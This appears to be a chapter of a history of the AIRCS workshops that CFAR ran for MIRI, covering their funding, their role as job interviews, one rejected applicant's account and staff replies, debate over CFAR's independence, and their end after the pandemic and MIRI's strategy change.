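Outside funders mostly gave general support to CFAR and MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists unrestricted grants of $150,000 to CFAR and $50,000 to MIRI. The fund recommended another $150,000 for CFAR in its *August 2019* (2019) list, and an anonymous donor then paid it.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, decided to end its general support for CFAR. It had given CFAR about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019, and recommended a final grant of $375,000 for 2020. It said it was mainly interested in CFAR's workshops because they brought people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it, which it hoped would lead very able people to more useful careers. By that standard, a workshop could succeed even if MIRI hired none of its participants. Neither funder's decision is a valuation of AIRCS, which was only one of the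 programmes their money supported.

MIRI's behaviour is better evidence of how much it valued the workshops. It ran eight more in 2019 and planned ten for 2020, when it knew what they cost and how the first recruits were doing. It called them the best way it knew to set talented people on a path towards alignment research. But it knew no better than CFAR who would have come anyway.

The value of a hire also depends on the value of the work. CFAR told donors that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should lower their estimate of CFAR. That December, Soares described MIRI's progress in 2019 as steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion, but still expected more exciting results soon. MIRI kept most of its new research private, so donors had little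 besides such reports to judge it by.

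## Could a workshop also serve as a job interview?

From the first year, MIRI used the workshops to get to know potential hires, and by the end of 2019 they were its usual source of new staff. CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) explains that the workshops made MIRI more familiar with candidates, which CFAR hoped would raise the average quality of MIRI's hires.

A coding test shows whether someone can program. MIRI also needed people who could think usefully about a problem that nobody knew how to state precisely, and it could hardly test this by discussing its private research. Four days of conversation gave its researchers a much larger sample of a candidate's thinking than an interview would, and gave candidates time to decide whether they liked the researchers.

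But MIRI also wanted the workshops to help participants decide whether to work on alignment at all. Anyone who came as a job candidate had good reason to admit their doubts so they could get help with that decision, but also had reason to hide them so they could get hired.

### Milchior's application

Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop* is mainly about this problem. A message from Shlegeris prompted him to apply. It urged every effective altruist who was a software engineer to do so if they could imagine wanting to work at MIRI. Milchior was neither an effective altruist nor a software engineer, but he decided to let MIRI judge whether he was suitable.

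He began with an online quiz run by the recruiting company Triplebyte, which he found extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important. He pointed out that MIRI raised money by persuading people that it was, so it had an incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He assumed this would end his application, but the interviewer didn't seem to mind. The second call covered programming and theoretical computer science and included a short exercise.

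MIRI then invited Milchior to a workshop and gave him a programming task to complete in two seven-hour days. It paid him for his time, and two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. Milchior did not understand why MIRI had invited him before it knew how he had done on the task. He did do well, and Shlegeris later explained that he had thought this very likely.

The workshop took place about a month later. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told Milchior that MIRI did not want to move forward with him "right now".

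### What made it awkward

During the circles, which were guided conversations about what people were feeling, Milchior understood that he should be as honest as possible about his emotions, in front of people who might influence whether he got an internship. In the classes on reasoning techniques, instructors asked participants to practise on a real problem. One of his biggest was that he needed a salary, and the person helping him solve it might also have a say in whether MIRI gave him one. The workshop was part of his job interview, and the organisers asked him to fill in a feedback form about it on the last day, before he knew the result.

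Milchior believed that the staff were sincerely there to meet people and teach, and that nobody was taking notes on him. When he first raised the problem, someone from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts, not as a job interview. He answered in his post that the staff's view did not settle whether it was an interview, since MIRI had decided against him based on what happened there.

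During a trip to the beach, Milchior told Shlegeris how hard he found the combination. Shlegeris could see why circling might be a problem but said there was nothing he could do. Milchior suggested warning candidates in advance that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them. He also said knowing the answer would solve his problem, then quickly added that he wasn't asking for it. He later admitted that adding this was dishonest. He was fairly sure he would be turned down and would have preferred to hear it, but he thought asking would lower his chances.

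He held back in the sessions too. He kept his main objection to the forecasting talk to himself, partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment". He also wanted to ask why MIRI was hiring developers, since he still had no idea what he would do if he got the job. But by then he expected a rejection, and it seemed in bad taste to remind people why he had come, so he went home without an answer to a basic question about the job. MIRI's secrecy about its research would have made a full answer difficult, but staff could have described an engineer's working day in general terms without revealing any results.

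These silences weaken the case for the workshop both as an interview and as a class. MIRI wanted to see how people reasoned about AI risk, and Shlegeris kept asking participants why they disagreed with him. But at least once, a participant kept a serious disagreement to himself because he was a candidate. Milchior did say openly that he doubted the risk was as high as the staff believed, and a MIRI employee told him that his questions showed he did not really understand it. He suspected that this was why MIRI rejected him, but he was puzzled because he had expressed the same doubts in his first call.

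### The replies from Shlegeris and Salamon

In comments under the post, Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop "indeed made the difference" to whether MIRI wanted to make an offer at that point. He thought Milchior was very clever and a good programmer, but had less background in AI safety than many candidates. For that reason, his best guess before the workshop was that Milchior would not suit MIRI immediately. Shlegeris invited him anyway because it would have been "really cool" if it had worked out, and concluded after the workshop that it had not. He hoped that Milchior would keep in touch.

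This answers the puzzle about the first call. Shlegeris already knew about the doubts and the missing background, and he was using the workshop to find out whether they mattered less than he feared. That was a reasonable, perhaps generous, use of a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else. But Milchior did not know the odds. He replied that hearing Shlegeris's guess beforehand would have helped him, because MIRI was such an unusual employer that he could imagine it hiring good developers and letting them learn about AI safety afterwards.

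Shlegeris agreed with Milchior about the awkwardness and wished he knew how to handle it better. His main strategy was to be as open and accurate with applicants as he could. He thought this made him unusually transparent, though it was often not enough. He also believed he did warn candidates about the awkwardness, and was somewhat surprised that it had surprised Milchior. Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten the warning. Shlegeris had not answered at the beach because he still needed to talk to his colleagues. He disagreed that circling meant being as honest as possible, but did not say in his comment what it did mean.

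Salamon stressed that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She listed several outcomes she would count as successes: some people went straight to MIRI, some came to several workshops over months or years while they learned about the field, some joined other organisations, and some realised that AI safety was not for them. She called AIRCS a long-term investment in having more computer scientists with some background in the subject.

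This is a good defence of the series, but it does not address Milchior's objection. He had already written that many participants were there for other reasons. He was complaining about the position of those who had applied for a job, for whom the workshop was an interview regardless of why others attended. Salamon did say that his discomfort made sense to her. She wrote that the organisers kept making small adjustments in response to feedback, and she wondered whether they would find a better format in time.

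MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to Milchior's review and pointed readers to the discussion with staff. MIRI was evidently not trying to hide the problem, since it drew its own supporters' attention to it.

### How far one account reaches

Milchior was one rejected applicant writing about a workshop in 2019. He acknowledged that the rejection had probably affected his views, and tried to write as much as he could before he heard the result. He also misremembered some of what other people had said. For example, he reported that the speaker on the worm simulation thought it was good that nobody had succeeded, but the speaker denied thinking this. His account of his own discomfort is much more reliable, and Shlegeris confirmed that the situation was awkward and that the workshop decided the outcome.

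Other accounts are scarce, and the favourable ones come mainly from people close to the organisers. Kmett, by then a MIRI employee, wrote that he had greatly enjoyed meeting Milchior, whose knowledge of logic and automata theory was exactly what he needed at the time. Another commenter who knew the community thought that most people at such events had a strongly positive experience and managed to ignore the hiring side. He said the same tension was common wherever potential employers and applicants socialised, but defended the format because he thought both sides learned more from several days together, with judgement suspended, than from a two-hour interview. One man who sympathised with Milchior wrote that he too had left an AIRCS workshop confused, though the event he had attended turned out to be "CFAR for ML" in 2016.

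Some of this must apply to 2018, when Shlegeris was already choosing participants and helping with recruitment. The people teaching and the people assessing therefore overlapped from early on. The organisers may not yet have used circling, and nobody has published what they told candidates in 2018 about how MIRI would use its impressions of them. It is also unclear how many participants had already applied for a job. Someone who came out of curiosity and received an offer months later would have had much less to worry about than Milchior did.

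### Was CFAR still independent?

The combination of teaching and hiring also affected how people saw CFAR. In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a critical account of her time around the two organisations. In the discussion that followed, a commenter guessed that CFAR had become "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon replied that this had been true for the previous few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true.

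Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR and MIRI for about three years each, argued in the same discussion that people greatly underestimated how distinct the two organisations were. He granted that they had a common origin, neighbouring offices and a shared lunch table, that both employed Salamon, and that CFAR ran programmes on MIRI's behalf. But he thought their managers, internal cultures, confidentiality rules and expectations of staff were very different. Another MIRI employee mostly agreed, though he thought the lunch table alone brought the two staffs together fairly often.

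A reader asked how CFAR could be so separate from MIRI and also be a channel into it. Both can be true, just as a recruitment agency can have its own management and culture and still do most of its work for one client. Judging by CFAR's own figures, 60 per cent seems a little high for 2018 and 2019, since about half of its workshop output went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research, and some of those people went elsewhere. But Salamon accepted the estimate, and she was in a better position to judge than almost anyone.

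Sabien wrote that between 2015 and 2018 CFAR mostly did not work as a channel into MIRI, although it ran the summer fellows programme and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. By his account, some of its staff then developed AIRCS as a more or less independent project that occasionally borrowed CFAR's logistical support. CFAR gradually put more into AIRCS, until it became one of CFAR's two or three most important activities. This account is in some tension with CFAR's statement that AIRCS had taken about a third of its staff time since 2018, though that figure may be an average over two years in which the share was rising. Sabien was also leaving CFAR during this period, and said that people who had stayed might correct him.

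CFAR's purpose had caused friction even earlier. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, written in December 2016, Salamon said she had mishandled things with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a rationality organisation that did not favour any cause. She expected to do better now that CFAR had a simpler and clearer mission. Three years later, in the progress report that openly described whom AIRCS served, CFAR admitted that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals, even to its own staff, and that people who knew it well often misunderstood what it was trying to do. Some people who attended or supported its programmes may therefore not have realised how much of its work was for MIRI.

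### Why the workshops ended

According to MIRI, the last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. MIRI had planned ten for 2020, but residential workshops with participants from all over the world became impossible when the pandemic arrived in March. In response, MIRI moved much of its work to more rural areas and relied more on remote working.

*I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* shows how this affected one programmer's application. She applied from Russia on 26 February 2020. Shlegeris rejected her after the online quiz but sent a list of tasks that might change his mind. She completed one, and he told her she had impressed him. About two months later, he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would contact her when it resumed, but he never did. In 2022 she concluded that MIRI had probably stopped needing programmers by the end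 of February 2020 and that COVID was mostly an excuse.

She correctly predicted that MIRI would not call, but the timing she proposed is doubtful. Two months before she applied, MIRI had said it expected to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It seems more likely that the pandemic first stopped the hiring and that MIRI's reason for hiring engineers disappeared while it waited. A former employee offered a more ordinary explanation for the silence, saying that MIRI tracked its applicants but had no system for checking whether it had forgotten any.

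The larger change came in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. Some of the project's staff were leaving, while others were trying to rescue it or moving on to different experiments.

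MIRI had originally wanted engineers for this research. Replying to the same programmer in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), Salamon gave two reasons for the slowdown. The pandemic had made it difficult to hold the in-person internships that MIRI often used to start new people, and some research programmes were regrouping before hiring again. She knew of three recent hires, all in specialised roles supporting particular people. Shlegeris had mostly left MIRI by then, but he still did some contract work, which she thought included handling applications.

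By October 2021, Salamon thought AIRCS had not restarted once vaccines were available mainly because the research had ended. MIRI had been paying the workshops' direct expenses and lending researchers to help run them, and it no longer had those programmes to recruit for. She and probably others at CFAR were interested in running something similar, but less closely tied to MIRI, if other groups would contribute money or researchers.

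MIRI moved further away from this kind of recruitment. In its 2024 strategy, it made policy and communications its top priority and described the engineering-heavy research as its focus from 2017 to 2020. In a 2023 notice on its AIRCS page, MIRI says it is not actively planning any workshops but may run more.
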